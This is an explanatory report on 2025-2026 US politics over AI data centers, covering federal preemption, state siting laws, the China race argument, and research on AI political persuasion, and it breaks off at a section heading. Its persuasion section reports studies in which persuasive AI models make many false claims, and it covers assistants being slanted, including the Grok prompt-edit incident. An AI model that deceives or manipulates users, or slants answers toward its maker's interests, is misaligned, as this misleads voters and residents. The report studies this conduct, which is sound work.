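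This helps explain why the industry put so much effort into preemption. A federal law that canceled state AI laws would replace dozens of fights with one, over a question that sounds technical. The industry ran into difficulty because that question drew wider attention.

### Preemption of state laws on AI

The first serious attempt to override state AI laws was in the Republican budget bill of 2025, whose House version would have barred states and localities from regulating AI for ten years. According to Center for American Progress Action, a liberal advocacy group, the ban would have covered local laws that limited data centers, but not laws that made them easier to build. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Opposition was somewhat weaker than that vote suggests, because Ted Cruz, the provision's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise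 collapsed. But few senators can have expected to win over voters by defending it. Republican leaders tried again with the annual defense bill late that year, and failed.

In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order instead. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so this one told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told federal agencies to look for funding they could withhold from states with "onerous" ones. It also called for a draft federal law that would preempt state AI laws but exempt those on data centers. Law360 called this exemption good news for state legislators who were planning data center bills. But the Center for American Progress pointed out in The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* that the funding threat has no such exemption. A state could therefore, in theory, lose federal money over a data center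 law.

Congress came closest to a bipartisan compromise in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have preempted state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them. In exchange, large developers would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations.

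Safety groups immediately attacked the draft. Brad Carson, who leads both Public First's Democratic super PAC and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". Carson's group had already begun running ads in Trahan's home state. In September, after accidents with AI agents over the summer, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other organizations asked the Senate for binding federal standards that states could exceed.

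Anthropic's position was less clear than its donations suggested, since a company can pay for a safety campaign and still want rules that suit its business. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, another bill by Obernolte and Trahan, and warned that it could forestall stronger rules later.

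By December 4, 2026, Congress had three major AI bills to consider, and none of them would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models:

| Bill | Sponsors | Main approach |
|---|---|---|
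| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for models' unintended actions |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Approval required before release of an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | Outside evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards |

Trahan proposed a three-year preemption in June but now sponsors a bill without one. The ads, the accidents and the elections may each have contributed to this change. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill. None of the bills has become law, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, Maloy. Most of that act's measures would take 18 months to begin.

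The SAFE AI Act could affect the buildout directly because it would let the government limit the "inputs" to developing the most advanced models. If those inputs include compute, the act could reduce demand for new data centers without mentioning land or electricity.

### Overriding towns

Preempting state laws on AI models would do little for a company that needs a site for a data center. If Congress had canceled New York's RAISE Act, Amazon would still be unable to build in Sunbury, Ohio. Other laws govern zoning and electricity rates, and MultiState notes that the administration's orders to speed up data centers don't override state authority over zoning or rates. The AI Now Institute's *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation* treats preempting AI model laws and preempting state and local control of data centers as parts of one campaign. The two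 efforts may share some supporters, but they would require different laws and face different opponents.

Congress could try to override local refusals with a new law, though it has not passed one. Gas pipelines are a precedent, since a company with federal approval for an interstate pipeline can force owners to sell land along its route. But a data center, unlike a pipeline, can usually be built elsewhere, so supporters of a federal siting law would probably have to rely more on national security arguments. Scott Segal of the law firm Bracewell (2026) predicted that the fight over local bans would not end in a decision to stop building data centers.

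States can act more easily because local governments get their zoning powers from them. West Virginia has gone furthest. The state legislature's *Authority to assist certified microgrid district projects* bars counties and cities from limiting a state-certified data center "in any way". They can't apply their zoning, noise or lighting rules to it, require a building permit or inspect it. The owner still pays local property taxes and service fees.

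*Capital control* (Aton and Tomich, 2026) reports that Fundamental Data, which plans a 500-acre data center in Tucker County, said the absence of local zoning and permitting under the law was a major reason it chose West Virginia. Local opponents fear the project will harm an economy that depends on tourism, but they cannot use county zoning or permitting to block it.

West Virginia passed the law in 2025, before data centers became a prominent national issue. In News From The States' *Empty promises*, Chris Anders, a Republican legislator who voted for it, described assurances that the Senate would deal with concerns about local input and water. In 2026 he proposed bills to add protections, but they got little support. The law has survived growing opposition, perhaps because opponents in a few counties don't have the majority needed to repeal it.

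Other states have gone less far. Some have given local governments less time to decide on permits or limited the grounds for refusing them, The Regulatory Review reports. In New Hampshire, a Republican bill that opponents saw as a threat to local control over data centers failed in 2026, a result Stavis (2026) celebrated in the opinion article *SB439 defeat*. Pennsylvania did the opposite of West Virginia by requiring local consent.

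Both parties have overridden towns on energy projects, so Democratic states might do the same for data centers. Michigan's Democrats limited townships' power to block wind and solar farms in 2023. Nearly 80 townships have since sued over how the state applies the law, but it remains in force. Companies such as Uber and Airbnb persuaded states to override cities a decade ago by complaining of a "patchwork" of local rules, and data center developers can make the same argument. But in 2026 many state politicians were competing to look tough on data centers, which makes a new law like West Virginia's harder to pass.

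### What the money has bought

AI money has probably bought some goodwill from members of Congress in safe seats, and it may have helped defeat Bores. But Leading the Future was founded to win national preemption, and Congress was further from passing it in December 2026 than in June. West Virginia's law is worth more to developers than any election result, but the state's leaders wanted the investment and may not have needed much persuading.

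Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. Leading the Future ended the cycle with just over $20 million. It has also spent less visibly, sending more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

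These results are only modest evidence against the prediction that money will overcome resistance, because companies spent so little. Hashim and colleagues expect AI spending in the 2028 elections to far exceed that of 2026. More ads may not help much when opponents can attack the source of the money, as Andrews did. The industry would probably gain more by spending to influence utility rules, permit deadlines and state laws that few voters follow. Opponents' best defense would be to make those issues as well known as preemption became in 2025.

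## The race with China as a reason to override local refusal

People who want the federal government to overrule towns usually appeal to national security. They argue that AI will decide which country is most powerful and that China can build faster than the United States. Congress has not taken over zoning in response, so presidents have used powers that it granted for other purposes.

### The argument as its supporters make it

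President Trump's executive order of July 23, 2025, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), contains an official version of this argument. It promises industrial plans that would "vault the United States further into the lead" in technologies essential to national security. The plans include AI data centers and the equipment that powers them.

Critics of moratoriums apply the same reasoning to states. *New York Data Center Moratorium is Bad for the State and America*, from the free-market think tank R Street, argues that New York's halt leaves the whole country more vulnerable. It quotes Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, whose response was "China wins." Other critics don't rely on the China argument. Omaar's *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Add Up* opposes a proposed national moratorium because its sponsors could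 address bills, jobs and AI safety separately without stopping construction.

The claim that China builds faster is well supported. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that China's government can override local opposition and speed up permits. China generated about a third as much electricity as the United States in 2000 and nearly two and a half times as much in 2024.

The race with China does not easily justify making a particular town accept a data center. A one-gigawatt campus is at most 2% of the capacity that SemiAnalysis thinks the industry may add in 2027, so no single refusal could decide the race. Hundreds of refusals might, even though each town is right that its own makes almost no difference. This is probably the best argument for letting a national government decide, but it only shows that enough places must accept data centers, not that any given place must.

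Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to stay ahead of China by hosting a larger share of the AI buildout. They don't ask for a faster buildout overall, and they say governments should not ignore legitimate concerns about land and energy.

### What federal powers can reach

The federal government can avoid some state and local controls by offering its own land, where local zoning usually doesn't apply. In his order, Trump told the Interior and Energy departments to offer sites and the Defense Department to lease land on military bases. President Biden had also offered federal sites, in an order that Trump's replaced.

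In July 2025, the Energy Department chose four federal sites for data centers, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the Idaho National Laboratory. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large American data center takes about two years from approval to first operation, so these sites have probably added little capacity yet. If a campus on federal land buys its electricity from the local utility, the state commission still regulates the sale.

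Federal land could provide sites for data centers in places that have turned against them. *San Diego cities push back on data centers* (Goldwasser, 2026) reports on local bans and moratoriums in San Diego County and cites a political science professor who thinks local action has limits. The county has several large military bases, which city bans would probably not cover.

Trump's order also tries to speed up federal environmental review for data centers that draw more than 100 megawatts, among other projects. It asks agencies to exempt more types of work from detailed study and presumes that federal aid worth less than half of a project's cost doesn't trigger a review. But these reviews apply only to federal actions, such as granting a permit, which helps explain why Spotlight PA found no clear acceleration.

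Emergency electricity orders have had more immediate effects. The energy secretary can order a power plant to keep running in an emergency, even if its owner and state regulators have agreed to close it. In April 2025, Trump cited demand from AI data centers, among other causes, when he told the Energy Department to use this authority more. The next month, the department ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open, eight days before it was due to close. It then did the same for the Eddystone plant near Philadelphia, and it has renewed both orders repeatedly. Campbell's owner put the net cost at about $80 million by the end of September 2025 and sought to recover it from customers across the region. Such orders keep power available for data centers, but they can also raise the electricity bills that people blame on data centers.

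The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets the president require suppliers to fill national security orders first and pay to expand production. He could use it to get transformers or gas turbines to a data center sooner, but not to rezone land. Congress let the act's power to take property expire in 1953. When Trump declared an energy emergency in January 2025, he directed agencies to recommend using the act where they thought it necessary.

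Federal authority over power lines comes closest to an override. Under a 2005 law, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can approve certain lines in corridors that the Energy Department designates, and the builder can then force owners to sell land along the route. A court ruled in 2009 that FERC couldn't use this power where a state had refused a line outright, so Congress extended the law to such refusals in 2021. Yet FERC approved no lines this way in the law's first 20 years.

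| Federal power | Use for AI since 2025 | Can it override local zoning? | Can it override state utility regulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building on federal land | Agencies have offered sites | Usually, on that land | Not for power from a local utility |
| Faster environmental review | In use, with no clear speedup | No | No |
| Emergency electricity orders | Old plants kept open, partly for data centers | No | Only to keep plants running |
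| Defense Production Act | Agencies told to consider it for energy | No | No |
| Approval of power lines | No line approved by 2025 | Yes, along the line's route | Yes, if a state refuses the line |

None of these powers would let a company build on private land in a town that has banned data centers.

### Whether voters accept the argument

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, but fewer accept this as a reason to build data centers. In June 2026, 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader, and another 34% thought it somewhat important, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). The share who thought it extremely or very important was 56% among people aged 65 and over and 26% among those under 30. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes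 that the public broadly shares the White House's view of AI as a race.

Support falls when a poll mentions the costs. Beecher Local's *Poll* (2026) reports a Center Square survey from the same month in which 54% of registered voters thought more data centers were not worth the strain on local electricity, water and infrastructure. Only 29% chose the opposing answer, that building them was important for national security and competing with China. Even among Trump's voters, 44% chose the first answer and 41% the second.

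A survey from the Rainey Center, a policy group, tested a similar choice in May. Its question first warned that companies might otherwise build in other countries, "including China", which should have helped the case for building at home. But 48% of voters still wanted to put local concerns first even if more data centers went overseas, and 28% wanted to make building at home easier. The gap had been 10 points in February. The Rainey Center's *Data Centers: Voters Are Persuadable* (2026) also tried out eight arguments for construction:

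| Argument | Net share who became more supportive |
|---|---|
| New data centers bring their own power and recycle water | 37% |
| They pay taxes that lower their neighbors' property taxes | 36% |
| They create blue-collar construction jobs | 35% |
| AI can keep prices low | 33% |
| AI will keep the economy growing | 31% |
| Without data centers, China will win the AI arms race | 30% |
| They make streaming and email cheap | 26% |
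| Otherwise China could get access to family photos and passwords | 24% |

People heard these arguments without rebuttals, so the scores are useful only for comparing the arguments with each other, and the top few are too close to rank. But arguments about China do not seem especially persuasive, and only 10% of voters ranked beating China as their first priority for data centers. Only 9% wanted the federal government to have the main say over whether a community gets one, which is a problem for anyone proposing a federal override.

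Polls on AI rules have similar results. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of voters in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if China took the lead. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, describes a March poll with a similar finding, though a coalition of artists with an interest in regulating AI paid for it. The accidents of mid-2026 can't explain why the argument does poorly, because both polls came before the Hugging Face break-in, and in 2024 TIME had already reported skepticism about racing China.

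The race argument may do more to keep Republican politicians on the industry's side. Republican candidates tended to stress beating China, while Democrats led the push to regulate or ban data centers, according to PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*.

### Trump's changing statements

Trump changed his tone several times in the fall of 2026 on whether AI is dangerous, but he kept supporting data centers. In July, he had told technology companies to win over their communities, adding, "You can't fight it. You have to go with it" (Raw Story, *Trump urges communities to ignore data center complaints*, 2026).

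On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. The next day, Trump acknowledged a need for some regulation but said the United States had to stay ahead because "whoever wins AI wins", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). A day later, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and blamed a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, which he said pleased only China. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that Trump also thought the only guardrail AI needs is a strong president.

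Trump sounded more cautious in October, after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies. The meeting led to a task force (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026)). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and it will consult consumers and religious organizations as well as companies (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026)). In an interview reported on November 9, after the Republicans' election losses, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails" and was open to working on them with Democrats, as long as the country didn't fall far behind China (Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026)). Ten days later, he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations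 that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026)).

These statements leave it unclear what rules Trump would accept for AI models, and none of them includes an offer to give towns more control over construction. His own account of the race also makes overriding towns less urgent. In late September, he refused to slow down or cooperate with China because "we're leading by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)). If the lead is that large, the delay from some zoning hearings probably would not erase it.

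### Could an authoritarian state win the physical race?

The lead might matter less if AI begins to run factories. In Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, its researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill consider whether authoritarian governments would have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, and whether such a country could lose the race to build human-level AI but still win industrial dominance. They expect the explosion to begin with AI directing human workers, before robots can build more robots on their own. At that stage, construction would still need workers, land and permits, which an authoritarian government can obtain by command.

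A delay would set a country back much further in an industrial explosion than it does now. Suppose two countries' robot factories double their capacity every T months, and one country starts d months late. The other will then have 2<sup>d/T</sup> times as much capacity. If capacity doubles once a year, a three-month permit dispute leaves the late country with about 84% of its rival's capacity. If it doubles every month, the same dispute leaves it with an eighth. Davidson and MacAskill discuss doubling times as short as a week. They also suggest that having twice a rival's GDP could be equivalent to a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance.

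For now, though, China is short of chips rather than places to put them. It had only 14% of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in 2025. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, its AI chip production was probably 1–4% of the American level that year and will be 1–2% in 2026. They think China already has enough land and power for every chip it can plausibly make. Building data centers faster would therefore gain it little. The United States can also protect its lead without any township's consent. In November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule meant to keep Chinese companies from using American chips in data centers in five other countries, including Singapore and Brazil.

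This reply weakens over time because China has put more than $150 billion into its chip and AI supply chain since 2014. If AI helped China build chip factories, construction speed could become decisive.

American companies' projects in the Persian Gulf also weaken the security case. The Trump administration has backed a large OpenAI data center in the United Arab Emirates, an autocracy within range of Iranian missiles and drones. Iran's military has publicly threatened the site, and by one estimate the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteenfold after fighting began. If AI data centers are so vital that a Michigan township may not refuse one, it is hard to explain why companies can safely build them in the Gulf. Supporters can answer that refusals at home push companies abroad, but that is a reason to build in a more willing American county first.

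Governments could also agree to ease the rivalry. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two countries held their first AI dialogue in September. In November, President Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). News Made Clear, a minor outlet, reports in *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026) that Trump then expressed interest in joint safety rules. Altman has also asked for international coordination and said that no competitive pressure "should justify recklessness".

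Rules on AI safety wouldn't necessarily limit construction, and no such agreement exists yet. But the prospect of an industrial explosion could make an agreement more likely. Another Forethought episode discusses how China pulling ahead in industry could shape a "grand bargain" between the two countries. If the United States expected to lose the industrial race, it would have reason to bargain while it still led in AI.

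### When security has overridden consent

The United States has removed people from their land for security reasons. In 1943, it gave some of the roughly 1,500 residents around Hanford, Washington, about a month to leave so that it could make plutonium for atomic bombs. The country was at war, the government owned the project, and Congress had given it the power to take land quickly. Residents could hardly argue about the project's purpose because the government kept it secret.

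Security claims have failed when those conditions were absent. In 1952, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorized it. In 1979, President Carter approved a plan to move 200 nuclear missiles among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah. Ranchers and eventually the Mormon Church objected, and President Reagan abandoned the plan in 1981, even though the Cold War was tense and the missiles were plainly military. The government had other places to put the missiles and later installed 50 in existing silos in Wyoming.

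AI data centers are more like the missile shelters than like Hanford. Other sites are available, the United States is not at war with China, and private companies would own most of the buildings and keep the profits. Many voters already believe the country is behind. In a Pew Research Center survey, 36% said China is more advanced in AI, and only 12% said the United States is. If fear of losing the race were enough to make people accept data centers, it should have had more effect by now.

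A visible defeat could change this, as losing the Crimean War changed Russia's policy on railways. A damaging attack by Chinese AI systems, or a war in which AI mattered, might persuade Congress to pass a federal siting law. Until then, the federal government is more likely to use the security argument to put data centers on military bases and keep old power plants open than to overturn a town's ban.

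## Whether AI persuasion could produce public consent

Fear of losing to China has not made most voters welcome data centers, but AI might be better than politicians at persuading them. To win consent this way, a company would have to get people talking to a chatbot, change their opinions, and make the change last while opponents argued back. The new opinions would then have to affect votes or permits. Researchers know much more about how a single conversation changes opinions than about the other steps.

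### What one conversation can do

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments, with 76,977 responses from adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, chatted for about nine minutes with one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statement again.

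The researchers also told the models to use different strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to moral values. Supplying a lot of facts and evidence worked best. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average, while training for persuasion helped more. When a second model chose the most promising of at least 12 replies at each turn, a small, freely available model became at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models.

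*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a companion study in *Nature* that tested whether chatbots could change support for candidates. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The shifts were small, but political advertising usually changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. The effects were much larger for a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalizing psychedelic drugs, perhaps because fewer people had firm opinions about it.

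Newer models are more persuasive than ordinary campaign material. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, chatbots raised support for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, while a human advocate's video raised it by 14.

The best evidence from 2026 is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 18,978 conversations between people and either an AI model or a human persuader. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. AI was more persuasive than every group, even after the debaters had spent about eight hours practicing against it and studying what it would have said. Its lead over the debaters disappeared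 only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person. It normally wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54.

| Researchers | What the AI argued for | Immediate effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The *Nature* team, as reported by Vargiu and Nai | A candidate in the 2024 US election | 2–3 points on a 100-point scale | About a third remained after a month |
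| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Positions on 707 UK issues | 9.4 points on average | 36–42% remained after a month, for GPT-4o |
| Chen and colleagues (2026) | In-state tuition for illegal immigrants | 20 percentage points more support | Not measured |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Positions on 10 UK issues | 12.9 points | 1.9 points remained after 5–10 months |

The last row reports the longest follow-up of this kind, and it suggests that a single conversation can't produce lasting consent. But a developer may not need lasting consent, because a referendum takes one day and a permit can stay valid long after voters have changed their minds again.

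Researchers also disagree about whether conversation makes AI much more persuasive. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The much larger *Science* study found that a conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a written message.

### Persuasion and accuracy

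The methods that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that a system combining the best methods would shift opinion by about 16 points, and by more than 26 among people who initially disagreed. It would make about 22 factual claims per conversation, six or seven of them false.

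The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. A model instructed to make things up told more falsehoods but was no more persuasive. The false claims probably appear because a model producing as many claims as it can runs out of good ones. Listeners rarely notice them. In the contest with human experts, people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied.

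Accuracy affects whether consent won through AI persuasion counts as real. Most studies found that data centers added little to the average household's electricity bill up to 2024, so an assistant could reduce some opposition just by explaining that research fairly. If it won people over with false claims about jobs or water, their consent would be manufactured.

### People who can look away

The participants in these experiments were paid and had agreed to take part. In the *Nature* study, they also knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). A resident who gets an unwanted message from a data center developer can delete it.

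In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) describe running an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot. The ad reached 8,253 users, 73 of whom wrote at least two messages. The researchers estimated from this that showing the ad to 130 million American adults would win only about 57,000 votes.

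They also estimated that persuading a voter costs $48–74 with a chatbot and $100 with video ads. But they assumed that ads keep only 1% of their experimental effect in the real world, while chatbots keep all of it. The experts they surveyed gave a median estimate of 14% for ads, which would reduce the cost to about $7 per persuaded voter. Chatbots have become more persuasive since then, but based on those numbers, ads could easily still be cheaper.

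Real campaigns have had similar trouble starting conversations. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) reports that one firm sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and got 20,000 to 30,000 conversations with its AI, or about one for every 100 texts. The head of Convos, a company that supplies such chatbots to campaigns, told Javaid that the long political text is finished and that its bots open with a sentence and a question. But AI's advantage over human experts came from long messages full of claims.

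People can also learn to resist AI persuasion. In two American experiments with about 3,200 people in total, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short warning reduced a persuasive chatbot's effect by nearly half. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a model persuades less when people think it is politically biased. People would easily suspect such bias in an AI company's chatbot that argued for AI data centers.

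### Opponents have chatbots too

Any advantage from AI persuasion would shrink if both sides used it. The models in the *Nature* study could move voters toward either candidate, and in the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, the models always produced arguments for the side the researchers chose. Cheap AI persuasion may even help a residents' group more than a developer, because the developer could already afford to hire people to make its case.

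The advantage could return if AI companies stopped their models from arguing against data centers. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Opponents could then turn to freely available models, which the 2025 experiments showed can be made very persuasive at low cost.

A changed opinion also has to lead to action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed the most opinions were not the ones that got the most signatures. AI changed opinions mainly among people who disagreed with the petition, and it got signatures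 mainly from people who already agreed.

This result is bad news for developers. Most Americans already oppose having a data center in their area, so opponents have more sympathizers to send to a council meeting or polling place. But the effect would probably be smaller outside a paid survey. Northeastern Global News reported that ordinary campaign texts raised turnout in the 2018 midterms by only 0.25 percentage points.

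People may be harder to persuade about their own losses than about national policy. The experiments were not designed to test people whose homes or jobs were at stake. In the contest with human experts, AI's lead was narrower among people who knew more about the issue. This is a small hint that personal experience makes people harder to persuade, since someone who has heard a data center's fans every night for a year knows a lot about the issue.

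Conventional persuasion has done badly so far. The industry's advertising did not prevent its defeats in the November 2026 elections. In Utah, 26% of voters supported a data center and 60% opposed it by the time the politician who had sped up its approval was ousted (Deseret News, 2026). These failures are weak evidence about how well chatbots would persuade people, though, because the industry mostly relied on ads.

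Officials may also approve a project without any change in public opinion. *Big Tech's PR Playbook for Overcoming Data Center Opponents* (Jackson and Totoni, 2026) reports that in Henry County, Indiana, more than 80% of the messages one commissioner received opposed a data center, but he and a colleague still voted to rezone the land. Developers may find two commissioners much easier to persuade than a county, and Jackson and Totoni think the industry is moving toward courting local leaders while keeping the public at a distance.

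### Fake grassroots campaigns

Companies can also try to convince officials that a data center project is more popular with their voters than it is. This doesn't require changing any voter's mind.

Several groups that present themselves as local or independent have documented close ties to the industry. Virginia Connects spent about $700,000 in fiscal 2024 on mailers, texts and other promotion for data centers. Jackson and Totoni report that its principal officer also heads the industry's Data Center Coalition, and that similar groups have appeared in at least five other states. The coalition's head describes the groups' work as community education. In New Mexico, a group called Elevate New Mexico promoted an OpenAI and Oracle project with mailers showing a stock-photo model, and gave a mailing address in Virginia. The state's ethics commission sued in April 2026 to make the group register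 as a lobbyist.

Online campaigns are harder to trace. Build American AI, the nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future, recruited social media influencers to promote data centers. The Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, says in its press release *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) that the resulting ads on TikTok and Instagram were undisclosed. Journalists have also alleged that Build American AI runs fake accounts on X. Separately, more than a dozen conservative influencers posted similar attacks on a bill to restrict chip exports to China. Johnston (2026), in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, took this as a sign of coordination.

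Jackson and Totoni found it unclear how much these groups had achieved. None of the data center campaigns they describe used chatbots to argue with residents, so the industry has barely tried the method that works best in experiments.

Opposition to data centers also attracts fake content. OpenAI banned a group of accounts, probably Chinese, that had used ChatGPT to write posts against data centers, but the posts got little attention, according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026). 404 Media found Facebook pages that appeared to publish AI-generated images attacking data centers to earn advertising money. Alethea (2026), a company that tracks online influence campaigns, found that Russia, China and Iran were amplifying the opposition but concluded that the opposition itself was real. Some investors still blame China for it, which could give officials an excuse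 to ignore their residents.

AI also makes it easy to flood a public consultation with comments. Planning Magazine reported that an air quality regulator in Northern California allegedly received AI-written comments on pollution rules in the names of real residents who said they had never sent them. If officials stop trusting written comments, they may pay more attention to people who attend in person. That would help opponents of data centers, who have been good at getting people to public meetings.

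### If most people ask an assistant

Many of these obstacles would disappear if people got most of their advice from AI assistants. A company would no longer have to start the conversation, because residents would ask their assistant what a proposed data center would do to their utility bills. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, and some of those conversations are about politics.

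Suppose a county of 100,000 adults is about to vote on a data center. The table assumes that talking to a persuasive AI wins over 20% of people, as in the tuition experiment, and that a seventh of the change lasts for months, as in the UK follow-up. It also assumes that 1% of adults would talk to a campaign's chatbot, and that 60% would ask an assistant they already used:

| | Campaign chatbot | Widely used assistant |
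|---|---|---|
| Adults who discuss the project with it | 1,000 | 60,000 |
| Supporters gained immediately | 200 | 12,000 |
| Supporters still gained months later | About 30 | About 1,700 |

These figures combine results from different issues and countries, so they are useful only for comparing scale. The campaign chatbot would have little effect on the vote. The assistant could turn a 59% vote against the project into a narrow approval if the conversations happened just before the vote and nobody answered its arguments. The effect might also last if people asked the assistant again every few weeks, but researchers have not yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

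To have such a large effect, an assistant would have to argue openly for the project, and users would probably notice. A subtler method would be to slant ordinary answers, for example by putting tax revenue first and not mentioning the noise. None of the campaigns that Jackson and Totoni describe involved a company slanting a major assistant's answers about data centers. That is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a small slant is hard to detect from outside.

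Companies can clearly change what their chatbots tell a very large number of people, and a single edit can be enough. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed within hours because the answers were so strange.

Some of the same companies also run the platforms where people discuss what they have heard. Musk's companies run X as well as Grok, Google owns YouTube, and Meta owns Facebook and Instagram. All three are building large data centers. A residents' group that organizes against a data center on Facebook therefore depends on a company with an interest in the outcome, even if Meta never interferes.

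Competition offers some protection, since users can compare assistants and switch. But it helps less on this subject than on most, because nearly every company that makes a leading assistant needs more data centers. Outside testing may work better. Researchers could regularly ask each assistant the same questions about local projects, check the answers for errors and omissions, and publish the results before people vote.

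## How far resistance slows AI development

Opposition to the AI buildout slows takeoff only if it delays compute or factories. The length of a moratorium is a poor guide to that delay. New York's one-year halt doesn't set AI back by a year, because companies keep building elsewhere.

### From the length of a ban to the length of a delay

Suppose computing capacity grows at a steady rate g, and a ban lasting T years removes a share x of the capacity that companies would have added in that time. Without the ban, capacity would end up e<sup>gT</sup> times as large as it started. With the ban, it ends up only 1 + (1 − x)(e<sup>gT</sup> − 1) times as large. The delay is T minus the time that capacity would normally take to grow by that smaller amount:

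Delay = T − ln(1 + (1 − x)(e<sup>gT</sup> − 1)) / g

If capacity doubles every year, a one-year ban that blocks 1% of additions causes a delay of about 2.6 days. Blocking 10% causes a delay of about 27 days, and blocking half causes a delay of about five months. Only a complete halt causes a delay of a full year. Faster growth slightly shortens the delay from a partial ban. If capacity triples every year, as Korinek and McKelvey estimate it did in 2025, blocking 10% causes a delay of about 23 days.

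The formula assumes that growth returns to its old rate when the ban ends. Companies might instead catch up by quickly using chips and sites they had held in reserve, a form of compute overhang, which would shorten the delay.

The delay could also be longer than the formula gives, because the formula leaves out how blocking one data center affects the rest of the buildout. That data center would have earned money that could have paid for the next one. If companies depend on that money, a ban lowers the growth rate, and the delay is x times T. Over one year this makes little difference, since a 10% loss causes a delay of 37 days instead of 27. Over five years, the same loss causes a delay of six months instead of 54 days.

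### How relocation reduces the loss

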